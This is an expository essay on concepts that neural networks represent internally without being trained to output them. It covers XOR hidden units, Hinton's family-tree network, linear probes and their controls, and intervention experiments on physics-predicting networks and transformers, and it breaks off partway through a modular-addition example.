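# Concepts that neural networks form without being trained to output them

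## What does a training objective require of a network's inside?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built out of many simple units. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Engineers choose a layout of units and collect inputs paired with the outputs they want. An automatic procedure then sets the details of the function, adjusting them until its outputs are close to the wanted ones. The procedure scores only the outputs, but researchers who examine the finished network often find that it also represents things it was not trained to output. For instance, a network trained only to name people's relatives may contain a unit that tracks which generation a person belongs to. Generation is then an intermediate concept, meaning a quantity,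 relation or category that the network represents internally but that is neither one of its inputs nor one of the outputs it is trained to give.

How well a training objective explains the concepts a network forms without being trained to output them depends on what the objective constrains. Even in very small networks, it leaves much of the network's inside undetermined.

### How an error at the output changes every layer

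Units are arranged in layers. Input units hold the numbers supplied from outside, output units hold the answer, and the layers in between are hidden. For each input, a hidden layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, called its hidden state. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the activity passing along it, and every unit has a bias, a constant added to the sum of its weighted inputs.

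Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure for finding weights on which most later work rests. The network first computes its answer from the bottom layer upwards. Unit j adds up what it receives and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ + biasⱼ

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

Here yᵢ is the activity of unit i in the layer below and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j. The value that an output unit ought to have is its target, d. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the targets:

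E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

The sum runs over every output unit and every training example. Hidden units do not appear in it.

Gradient descent then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers E, and repeats this many times. For a weight leading into an output unit the direction is easy to find, since comparing the unit with its target shows whether it was too high or too low. A hidden unit has no target. The way round this, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, derive at greater length, is to give every unit an error signal δ and to compute the signals from the top layer downwards:

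output unit: δⱼ = (dⱼ − yⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

hidden unit: δⱼ = (Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

Each weight changes by ε δⱼ yᵢ, where the learning rate ε is a small constant. The target d appears only in the first formula. A hidden unit's signal comes entirely from the units it feeds, in proportion to the weights that connect them. Training therefore adjusts a hidden unit in whatever direction would have improved the output, given all the other weights at that moment, and what the unit comes to represent is a by-product of those adjustments.

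Chance also affects what a network's hidden units learn to represent. Training starts from small random weights because, if all the weights began equal, hidden units feeding the same outputs would receive identical error signals and could never become different.

### Exclusive-or, solved twice

The exclusive-or function has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. A network without hidden units cannot compute it. Suppose the output turns on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t. The input (0,0) must leave it off, so t cannot be negative. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must each turn it on, so w₁ and w₂ both exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so (1,1) also turns the output on when it should be off.

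Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR, where the output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and they can compute it in different ways. In Solution A, one hidden unit turns on when at least one input is on, and the other turns on when both are. The output turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. In Solution B, one hidden unit turns on when only the first input is on, and the other turns on when only the second is. The output turns on when either unit is on.

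| Input | Target | A: at least one on | A: both on | A: output | B: only first on | B: only second on | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both output columns match the target in every row, but the hidden states differ. Solution A gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same hidden state, so no later layer could recover which input was on. Solution B gives those two different hidden states but gives (0,0) and (1,1) the same one. A perfect score on the targets therefore doesn't determine which of the two distinctions the network keeps.

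Both solutions occur in practice. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) lists five sets of weights that solve the problem with two hidden units. Running the four inputs through the published weights shows that the fifth set is Solution A and the second is Solution B. Both came from a random search, which changes the weights at random and keeps a change if it lowers the loss. Gradient descent produced the first set, whose hidden units turn on for "neither input is on" and "the inputs are not both on". These are the negations of Solution A's two concepts, and they merge the same pair of inputs.

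Infinitely many weight settings compute exclusive-or, as Yang and colleagues point out, but they fall into a small number of kinds. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, sorted networks of this layout by the logical function that each unit computes. If units are either on or off, each of the three can compute 14 functions, which gives 14³ = 2,744 combinations, and 16 of these yield exclusive-or. Eight merge (0,1) with (1,0), as Solution A does, and the other eight merge (0,0) with (1,1), as Solution B does. The volumes Bland gives imply that, if all nine weights are drawn evenly from a fixed range, networks that compute exclusive-or belong to Solution B's family twice as often as to Solution A's. This ratio is a poor guide to what training will find, because gradient descent does not draw weights that way, and the one gradient-descent solution in the list of five belongs to Solution A's family.

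Training also does not always produce the features a designer would choose. In their book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues drew an exclusive-or network with direct connections from the inputs to the output and a single hidden unit that detected when both inputs were on. When they trained a network with that layout, its hidden unit learned to detect when neither input was on, after 558 passes through the four cases.

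### Three things "not required" can mean

"The objective did not require this concept" can mean three different things, and one can be true of a concept without the others being true.

In the weakest sense, a network forms a concept without being trained to output it if the concept is absent from the training targets. This is true of every intermediate concept by definition, and it doesn't show whether the network could easily do without the concept. An example is the parity problem, which extends exclusive-or to longer inputs. The target is 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 if it is even. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with four inputs and four hidden units on all sixteen patterns, and the number of hidden units that turned on came to equal the number of zeros in the input, whichever positions the zeros were in. The hidden layer thus distinguished five counts.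 The target had only two values, but counting is the natural way to work out parity.

A stronger claim is that a feature is dispensable, meaning that some optimal solution to the scored prediction does not use it. "Both inputs are on" is dispensable for exclusive-or, because Solution B solves the problem and has no unit for it. But dispensability is a property of the task, so a particular network may still depend heavily on a dispensable feature. With the fifth set of weights from Yang and colleagues, the output for (1,1) is about 0.001, but it rises to about 0.999 when the "both on" unit is held at zero.

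A feature that isn't needed for the present output may also be useful for something else. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, describe a method that first trains layers to reconstruct unlabelled inputs and then trains the network to classify them. They accept that the first stage may pick up all sorts of structure that is irrelevant to the classification, though it was needed for reconstruction.

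The strongest claim is that no computation uses the information. Suppose the exclusive-or network had a third hidden unit that copied the first input, with a weight of zero on its connection to the output. The first input would then be decodable from that unit, meaning that a probe (a small model trained to read a chosen property off hidden states) could recover it, but no output would depend on the copy. Trained networks contain fainter traces of such unused information. In the fifth set of weights, the "both on" unit should be off for both (0,1) and (1,0), but its activity is graded, at about 0.05 for the first and 0.19 for the second. A probe could use that difference to tell the two inputs apart, although the output is close to 1 for both and the difference doesn't help with the task. Information is incidental if it remains in hidden states but no later computation is known to use it.

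A network uses a concept when changing the concept in the hidden state changes the output in the way we would expect from the concept's meaning. Testing this requires an intervention, which is an edit to the hidden state during a run, such as holding the "both on" unit at zero.

### The family-tree network

Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, and the hidden concepts a network learns for it are simple logical operations. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) first clearly showed that training could produce more familiar concepts. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues later credited this line of work as the first to show a network learning useful internal codes for symbols, though on toy data.

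The data were two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. Twelve relationships (father, aunt, nephew and so on) yield 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and the relative or relatives who fit. The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships, and one output unit for each person. Given Colin and "has-aunt", the network should turn on two output units, because Colin has two aunts. Between the input and output units, one group of 6 units received input only from the person units, and another group of 6 only from the relationship units. A layer of 12 units combined the two groups, followed by a layer of 6.

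This coding is deliberately uninformative. Each person has a separate unit, so any two people are exactly as different as any other two. Neither the inputs nor the targets contain a label for nationality, age or descent, and those properties can be inferred only from the facts taken together.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, passing through them 1,500 times, and then examined the weights from the 24 people into their group of 6 units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded which of the three generations a person belonged to, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. A third encoded which branch of the family a person came from. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the corresponding place had very similar hidden states, and what the network learned about one tree could carry over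 to the other.

Units that encode nationality or generation would help the network more than units devoted to single facts, because they support rules that apply to many facts. The relatives of an English person in this data are all English, so nationality rules out half of the possible answers. A husband belongs to the same generation as his wife, and a father belongs to the generation above his child. Hinton calls a rule of this kind a micro-inference.

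None of the 6 person units encoded sex, though it is perhaps the first thing a person would note about someone in a family tree. Hinton's explanation is that each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer, which makes the first person's sex redundant. One of the 6 relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that adding a word like "spouse" would have created pressure to encode the first person's sex as well. The network formed the concepts that helped it answer these particular questions, whether or not a human reader would consider them important.

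The four held-out facts tested whether the network used the concepts. Hinton trained and tested two networks that started from different random weights. One got all four facts right and the other got three. Simple association between input and output units would have done badly, because the person in each held-out question had appeared in training only with other answers. Still, eight test answers are a small sample, and Hinton identified the concepts from the weights without editing any unit to see whether the answers changed. The large weights into the nationality and generation units are indirect evidence that the network used those units, because Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent after every update, so a weight could stay large only if it kept helping to reduce the error.

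### What "concept" means here

Hinton preferred to avoid the question of whether a unit that tracks generation amounts to a concept of generation. He suggested that one can list the people for whom a unit is active and leave aside whether the network understands what "old" means.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) puts that suggestion into philosophical terms. A concept's extension is the set of things that fall under it, and its meaning includes its links to other concepts, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Räz ties having a concept to having certain abilities and does not require mental states or consciousness. On this view, a network shows through its patterns of activity that it has a concept's extension, and it has some of the meaning if it also represents some of the links. Räz gives the example of a network that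 learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars and formed a unit for airplanes, although airplanes were not among its trained classes.

According to Räz, examples never fully determine a meaning. A network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. The same problem arises even in the exclusive-or network, where a unit that is on only for (1,1) could represent "both inputs are on" or "the inputs add up to two". No experiment confined to the four possible inputs could decide between them.

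Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more reluctant to use the word "concept". People can keep enriching a concept by connecting it with others, and they can apply it to new kinds of problem. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise one fixed loss acquires anything so flexible, but allows that it might be easier to defend attributing concepts to later systems. Boge therefore uses the term "functional concept proxy" for something in the network that plays the same causal role as a concept within a given set of tasks but fails to play it in some task outside that set.

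Intermediate concepts are defined by their causal role, which does not imply human-like understanding. In Hinton's network, the unit that encodes a person's generation helps produce answers about the 24 people in its two family trees. The network cannot apply the concept to a twenty-fifth person because it has no input unit for them.

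## How can one tell whether a network has a concept, and whether it uses it?

Hinton could find nationality and generation in the family-tree network by looking at its weights, because a group of six units is small enough to inspect by eye. A hidden state in a larger network contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a concept rarely corresponds to a single unit. More often it corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of many units' activities. Researchers usually train a probe to test whether the concept can be decoded from the hidden state, then edit the hidden state to test whether the output depends on the concept. Either step can produce false positives and false negatives.

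### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum represents the pendulum's energy. The researcher freezes the weights, runs many inputs through the network, and records the hidden state h at one layer for each input, together with the true energy f. A linear probe predicts the energy as a weighted sum of the numbers in h:

f̂ = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

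Ordinary least squares picks the weights w and the constant b that make the total of the squared errors (f − f̂)² as small as possible. Dividing w by its length gives û, the direction along which the probe reads energy. The researcher then scores the probe, preferably on inputs that played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − f̂)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average energy. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. If the concept is a category, such as noun or verb, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the category with the highest sum. Its score is then its accuracy.

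Researchers often keep probes linear because a more flexible probe could itself compute the concept. For example, if a hidden state only copied the two inputs of exclusive-or, a probe with hidden units could compute the answer even though the network had not computed any part of it. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that nonlinear probes have recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, so a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

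### Meaningless labels and untrained networks

Even a linear probe learns from its training examples, and a high score may partly reflect that learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in English sentences from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these random tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word went with which tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

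A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer.

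*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The ideal solution is then a lookup table, and the task hardly resembles language. Selectivity is therefore more useful for deciding which probe to trust than for measuring how much of a concept a hidden state contains.

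The other control is to fit the same probe to a network with the same layout but random, untrained weights. Such a network still passes on much of the input, and its units compute many different combinations of it, some of which happen to track the concept. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that this could account for nearly all of the probe's score. A linear probe for how drug-like a molecule was scored 0.586 on the hidden states of a trained molecule-generating network and 0.581 on those of an untrained copy. Training had changed the network, since only the trained one could generate good molecules, but the probe's scores didn't reflect this change.

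Comparing probe scores with those from untrained networks matters most when the scores are modest. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) used probes to test for mathematical properties that the networks had not been trained to report. The average R² was 0.215 for untrained networks, 0.207 for networks trained on one other property, and 0.308 for those trained on eight. Without the untrained baseline, 0.207 could be mistaken for evidence that networks trained on one property had also learned about others.

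Some findings pass both controls comfortably. *Inside the Loop* (2026) probed for the intermediate items in networks that follow a chain of links from one item to the next. The accuracy of probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance (1 in 16), and that of probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 0.19.

The untrained baseline is useful for other methods too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper collects cases in which several kinds of analysis, including some that edit hidden states, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

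Neither control shows that later layers use what the probe reads, and neither rules out that the probe is reading something correlated with the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which is related to part of speech. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that one model, Qwen3 14B, often had readable information about which category a thing belonged to, but editing the corresponding directions only weakly changed the words the model predicted.

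### Erasing a direction

The simplest edit removes whatever the hidden state contains along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h · û) û

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that erasing the direction a probe reads may leave the concept elsewhere in the network, so neither a drop in performance nor the lack of one establishes whether the network needs the concept. Suppose a hidden state stores a quantity y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y perfectly from the second copy. The network fails if later layers read the first copy and performs as before if they read the second, but y is still present in both cases.

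Jiang trained small networks of five kinds on tasks that require a running record, such as the parity of all the bits so far. After Jiang erased one direction, a new probe was nearly always as accurate as the original. On parity and on a task of composing permutations, the erasure reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9 per cent, which researchers would usually take as evidence that the networks weren't using the information. But the networks in the parity task had been trained to output parity, so they must have depended on it somewhere, and the single-direction test failed to detect this.

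Jiang's remedy is to fit a probe, erase its direction, fit another to what remains, and continue until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions are gone. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task, this removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the network's above-chance accuracy. Erasing the same number of random directions removed at most 4 per cent. Many runs reached the 100-direction limit while a probe could still beat chance, so the remedy isn't complete. In one run, a new probe was at chance after 23 erasures, yet the network still solved parity, presumably because the information had survived in a form that no linear probe could read.

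### Replacing a value: the pendulum experiment

Erasing a concept shows at most that the output gets worse without it. A more specific test gives the concept a different value and checks whether the output changes to match. The new value comes from the network's own hidden state for another input, the donor. If s is the original input and s′ the donor, the edited hidden state is

h(s→s′) = h(s) + û (û · h(s′) − û · h(s))

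For example, if û is (1, 0), the original hidden state is (3, 4) and the donor's is (7, 1), the result is (7, 4), which differs from the original only along û.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, applied this test to networks that predict physical systems. Their main example received a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω and predicted both a moment later. The pendulum's energy is

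E = ½ω² − g cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity. It stays constant as the pendulum swings, and it is neither an input nor a target. A linear probe recovered it from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then replaced the energy component for many pairs of inputs, and measured the correlation τ between the difference in the pair's energies and the resulting change in the output. A τ near 1 would mean that the prediction followed the donor's energy. They found a τ of −0.01, and concluded that the network represents energy without using it.

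Next they froze the hidden layer and trained a new readout on it to output the pendulum's turning point, the largest angle of its swing. The pendulum is momentarily still at that angle, so E = −g cos θ_max, and the energy alone determines θ_max. With this readout, the same replacement gave a τ of +0.97.

Other systems showed a similar contrast:

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, network's own prediction | τ, new readout |
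|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | energy | 0.99 | +0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle under a central force | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Kepler orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Poseidon-B, in the last row, is a network with 158 million parameters that other researchers had already trained to simulate physical systems. Liao and Cao tested it on simulated fluid flows and trained only the probes and the new readout. The result makes it less likely that the pattern occurs only in tiny networks.

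There is good reason to expect a next-state predictor to ignore energy, since the angle and velocity already determine the next state and energy is a function of the two. Whether a network represents energy at all may therefore depend on its task. In a network that predicted the next state of a wave, a probe recovered energy with an R² of only 0.13. When Liao and Cao trained a network on the same system to output a quantity tied to energy, the R² was 0.99. They list the wave's energy among their examples of a quantity that is decodable but unused, but the next-state network barely encoded it.

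Liao and Cao also connect use to accuracy outside the training range. They tested twelve networks trained on a task with a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Outside the training range, the networks that relied on the shortcut had an accuracy of 0.14 and the others 1.00. The probe didn't distinguish the two groups, because all twelve networks encoded the relevant quantity with an R² of 1.00. But τ for the new readout minus τ for the network's own output was about −0.13 in the first group and +0.66 in the second, and across the twelve networks this difference correlated with accuracy at 0.97. However, the networks fall into two tight clusters, and any measure that separates two such clusters will give a correlation close to 1, so the experiment doesn't show that a somewhat larger difference goes with somewhat better accuracy.

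### Does the objective decide?

Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity it represents. The pendulum experiment supports the narrower claim that the hidden layer could serve another purpose. The +0.97 comes from a new readout attached to frozen features, and the original network still does what it did before. A readout trained to compute something that depends on energy, from features in which energy is easy to read, will naturally depend on energy. This doesn't show what the whole network would have learned under another objective. The wave comparison is better evidence for their conclusion because it involves networks trained on different objectives, though it concerns whether energy is present more than whether it is used.

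The new readout is still useful for checking the edit. If the replacement had changed neither output, the edit might have been too weak to have an effect.

τ can also be low because the network stores copies of the concept elsewhere, as in Jiang's example. Liao and Cao varied the width of the pendulum network's hidden layer and measured τ for a readout trained on an energy-related target. At widths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units, τ was 0.36, 0.61, 0.70, 0.37 and 0.19, although the probe's R² stayed near 0.98 from width 8 onwards. The widest network's readout must use energy to predict its target, yet editing one direction reveals little of that dependence. Liao and Cao attribute the fall in τ to redundant copies and treat their positive results as lower bounds. Such copies could also hide dependence in their negative results, though they report that editing subspaces of 5 and 16 dimensions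 did not change their conclusion about the pendulum's next-state prediction. The size of the contrast also depends on how one measures it. A more conservative estimate for the pendulum gives +0.173 instead of +0.97, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.061 to 0.284, which is still clearly above the −0.010 for the network's own prediction.

The τ of −0.01 has a more basic problem. Liao and Cao compute τ from one coordinate of the predicted state, and both of a pendulum's coordinates are positive in one direction and negative in the other. But a pendulum swinging left at a given speed has the same energy as one swinging right. If the data contain both kinds of swing equally, higher energy goes with larger positive and larger negative velocities, and the two cancel in the correlation. Even copying the donor's entire hidden state, which would certainly change the prediction, would then give a τ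 near zero. The slopes they compare with those from random edits have the same problem. The size of the change in the prediction, whatever its sign, would be a fairer measure. The network probably does ignore energy, but the main reason to think so is that the task doesn't require it to use energy.

Liao and Cao also propose that whether a quantity appears to be used depends on how it relates algebraically to the output. Their main evidence is a system of two bodies joined by a spring, where τ for momentum went from −1.02 to +0.60 when they replaced the output with a nonlinear function of momentum. But τ is a correlation, so it can't be lower than −1, and elsewhere they give −0.69 for the same case. The −1.02 must be an error or a different quantity, and the proposed rule needs a cleaner test.

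Finally, their test covers a single small step of prediction. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) examined networks that learned from video of a pendulum and then ran on their own predictions for many steps. Readouts from untrained networks also correlated strongly with energy, so the correlation alone was weak evidence that the networks had learned it. But the learned quantity was absent when the training pendulums lost energy to friction, and correcting its drift during long runs improved the predictions of every network trained on frictionless motion. A quantity that is redundant for predicting the next step may therefore still help keep long predictions accurate.

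### When the probe picks the wrong direction

An edit can also fail because the probe chose a direction that the network doesn't use, although the network does use another direction for the same concept. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why ordinary least squares tends to do this. They describe the hidden states by directions along which the activity varies independently. The probe's weight on each of these is

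weight = covariance with the concept / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero, and the version with a penalty is called ridge regression. Consider a direction that barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance with the concept of 0.001. Least squares gives it a weight of 10. A direction that the network really uses, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, gets a weight of only 0.5. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.45, and the probe points almost entirely along the second.

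Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, using people's years of birth. They replaced the component of the model's activations along a probe's direction with its value for someone born in another decade, then measured how far the model's predicted decade was from that person's. With a least-squares probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. With a ridge probe, which penalises large weights, it was 7.1. A direction found by optimising the effect of the edit did only slightly better, at 6.4. So the model had a usable direction for birth year, but the least-squares probe did not find it.

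Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably catch the problem. In a small network trained to predict symbols from a random process, the least-squares probe decoded the process's hidden state about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe on held-out sequences. Yet editing along the least-squares probe's direction had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by how well the edits work, even if this makes decoding somewhat less accurate. Liao and Cao used ridge probes but tuned them for decoding.

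### Edited states the network never produces

A successful edit can also be misleading, because replacing part of a hidden state combines pieces of two natural states, and the result may be a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural hidden states for some category fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so outside the disc.

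If later layers ignore the unusual part of an edited state, that part does not undermine a claim about what drives the output. But it may activate units that are otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to category A when any of three hidden units turns on. They edit states from category B by adding the average difference between the two categories, a common technique. The network then outputs A, as intended, but for one of the two B states it does so only because the edit turns on the third unit, which no natural input does.

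Grant and colleagues also found edited states outside the natural range when they applied three widely used methods to real networks. Training the edits to stay close to natural states reduced the problem, and when this pressure was weak, the edits worked as well as before. They have no general test for which departures are harmful, because that depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

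### Why the same edit works in one place and fails in another

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analyse how strongly a small edit along a direction v changes the probability that a language model's next word will express a given concept. To a first approximation the change is a product of three terms:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv lists how much the edit shifts the model's score for each word, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first term, capacity, is small if later layers barely respond to movement along v. The second, responsiveness, depends on the context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words, so it is close to zero when those words are nearly impossible or nearly certain.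 The last term, alignment, measures whether the edit favours the concept's words over others, and it can be negative.

In tests on four language models and 50 concepts, the effect of an edit was 84 per cent smaller where capacity was low and 95 per cent smaller where responsiveness was low. Where alignment was low, the edit could make the concept's words less likely. Shafran and Geva illustrate this with the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Adding a direction for green at the last word has high capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. Adding it at the earlier word "green" has lower capacity but an alignment of 0.88, and changes the probability of the answer "green" more. A researcher who tried only the last position would underestimate how much the answer depends on the direction. A failed edit in one context is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

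Some concepts also have to be edited along several directions at once. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a network with a 192-number hidden state to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They edited the hidden state once, as if one object's velocity had changed, and then let the network run for twelve steps without further input. This is a harder test than changing a single output, because the network itself has to carry the new velocity through later positions and collisions. Of the edits they tried, the smallest that met their criteria was confined to four dimensions. The procedure failed its specificity checks when they edited an object's position in the same network.

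## Do networks represent quantities and relations they are never asked to output?

*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) starts with the ratio of two numbers, a much simpler quantity than a pendulum's energy. It studies transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for each position in a sequence. Its attention layers bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and its feed-forward layers compute on each position by itself.

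### A ratio that never appears in the data

Each training sequence consisted of pairs (x, y) with y = wx. The ratio w stayed the same within a sequence and differed between sequences. After some number of pairs, the network received a new x and had to predict its y. Neither the inputs nor the targets contained w.

It might seem that the network must work out w, but it has an alternative. Suppose the first pair is x₁ = 0.2 and y₁ = 0.1, and the next x is x₂ = 0.6:

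- w = y₁/x₁ = 0.5, so y₂ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- x₂/x₁ = 3, so y₂ = 3 × 0.1 = 0.3

Both methods are exact, so we can't tell from a correct prediction which ratio the network represents. We have some reason to expect w in a long sequence, because every pair gives the same value for it, whereas the network would have to compute x₂/x₁ again for each new x.

Kantamneni and colleagues define an intermediate as a quantity that a transformer uses during its computation but that is not a direct input or output. If X is the input and Y the output, the network computes Y = g(X, I), where g is the method and I the intermediate. Here I is w, and g multiplies it by x. This is narrower than "intermediate concept", which also covers quantities that a network represents without using. They propose four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method:

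1. A probe can recover I from the hidden states.
2. Predictions are better where the network represents I better.
3. I accounts for almost all the variation in some hidden state.
4. Changing I to another value I′ in the hidden state changes the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

They call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. The third involves no edit, so it is less causal than its label suggests.

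They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers. The larger ones usually encoded w linearly, but many of the smaller ones did not encode it at all. They attribute the difference to larger networks having more chances of starting with weights that training can turn into a good representation of w. Networks that encoded w well also tended to predict well.

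For the fourth criterion, they calculated what the hidden state should be if w were 0.5, inserted it, and divided the network's output by x to get the implied ratio. The edit fully worked in 4 of the 25 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. In a few of the partial successes, the network encoded the square of w, which is the same for 0.5 and −0.5, and its outputs after the edit implied both values. The four full successes are good evidence that a network can learn to use a ratio it was never given. The 16 failures are harder to interpret because some of those networks may hold other copies of w.

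### Three ways to predict a spring

Kantamneni and colleagues then applied their criteria to a mass oscillating on a spring. The network saw the position x and velocity v at a series of moments and had to predict both at the next one. Without friction, the exact answer after a time step Δt is

x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

where ω sets how fast the mass oscillates. The network received neither ω nor Δt. The four coefficients that multiply x and v do the job that w did in the simpler task.

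The researchers compared three methods from numerical analysis. The matrix exponential method uses the four exact coefficients. A Taylor expansion approximates them by adding up powers of Δt, and a linear multistep method extrapolates from the rates of change at several earlier moments. Each method has its own intermediate, so they could run the same tests on all three:

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
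|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score for the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Most hidden-state variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that still beat guessing after the edit | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential did best on every test, but the other two intermediates also scored well above zero. All three depend on the same ω and Δt, so probes can partly recover the others from a network that represents only one. To test whether this explained the scores, the researchers built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. Probes for the other two intermediates scored about as well on these as on the real networks, which suggests that their scores were a by-product of the networks representing the matrix exponential.

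They conclude that the networks probably use the matrix exponential, possibly alongside other methods. Their comparison did not include the rule that the next position equals 2cos(ωΔt) times the current position, minus the previous position. A network following this rule would need only one of the numbers in the matrix, but a probe for the whole matrix would still score fairly well. The result also weakened when they added friction. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in any hidden state.

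### Adding numbers by turning a dial

A person solving the same problem might write down ratios and coefficients, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a network using quantities that few people would think of. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Each number had its own input unit, like the people in Hinton's family trees, so the inputs didn't show the numbers' order. The network learned to place the numbers around a circle, represent each one by the sine and cosine of its angle, and add the angles.

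A 12-hour clock shows how this works with easier numbers. On a clock, 10 + 5 = 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The standard formulas for adding angles give

cos(300° + 150°) = 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

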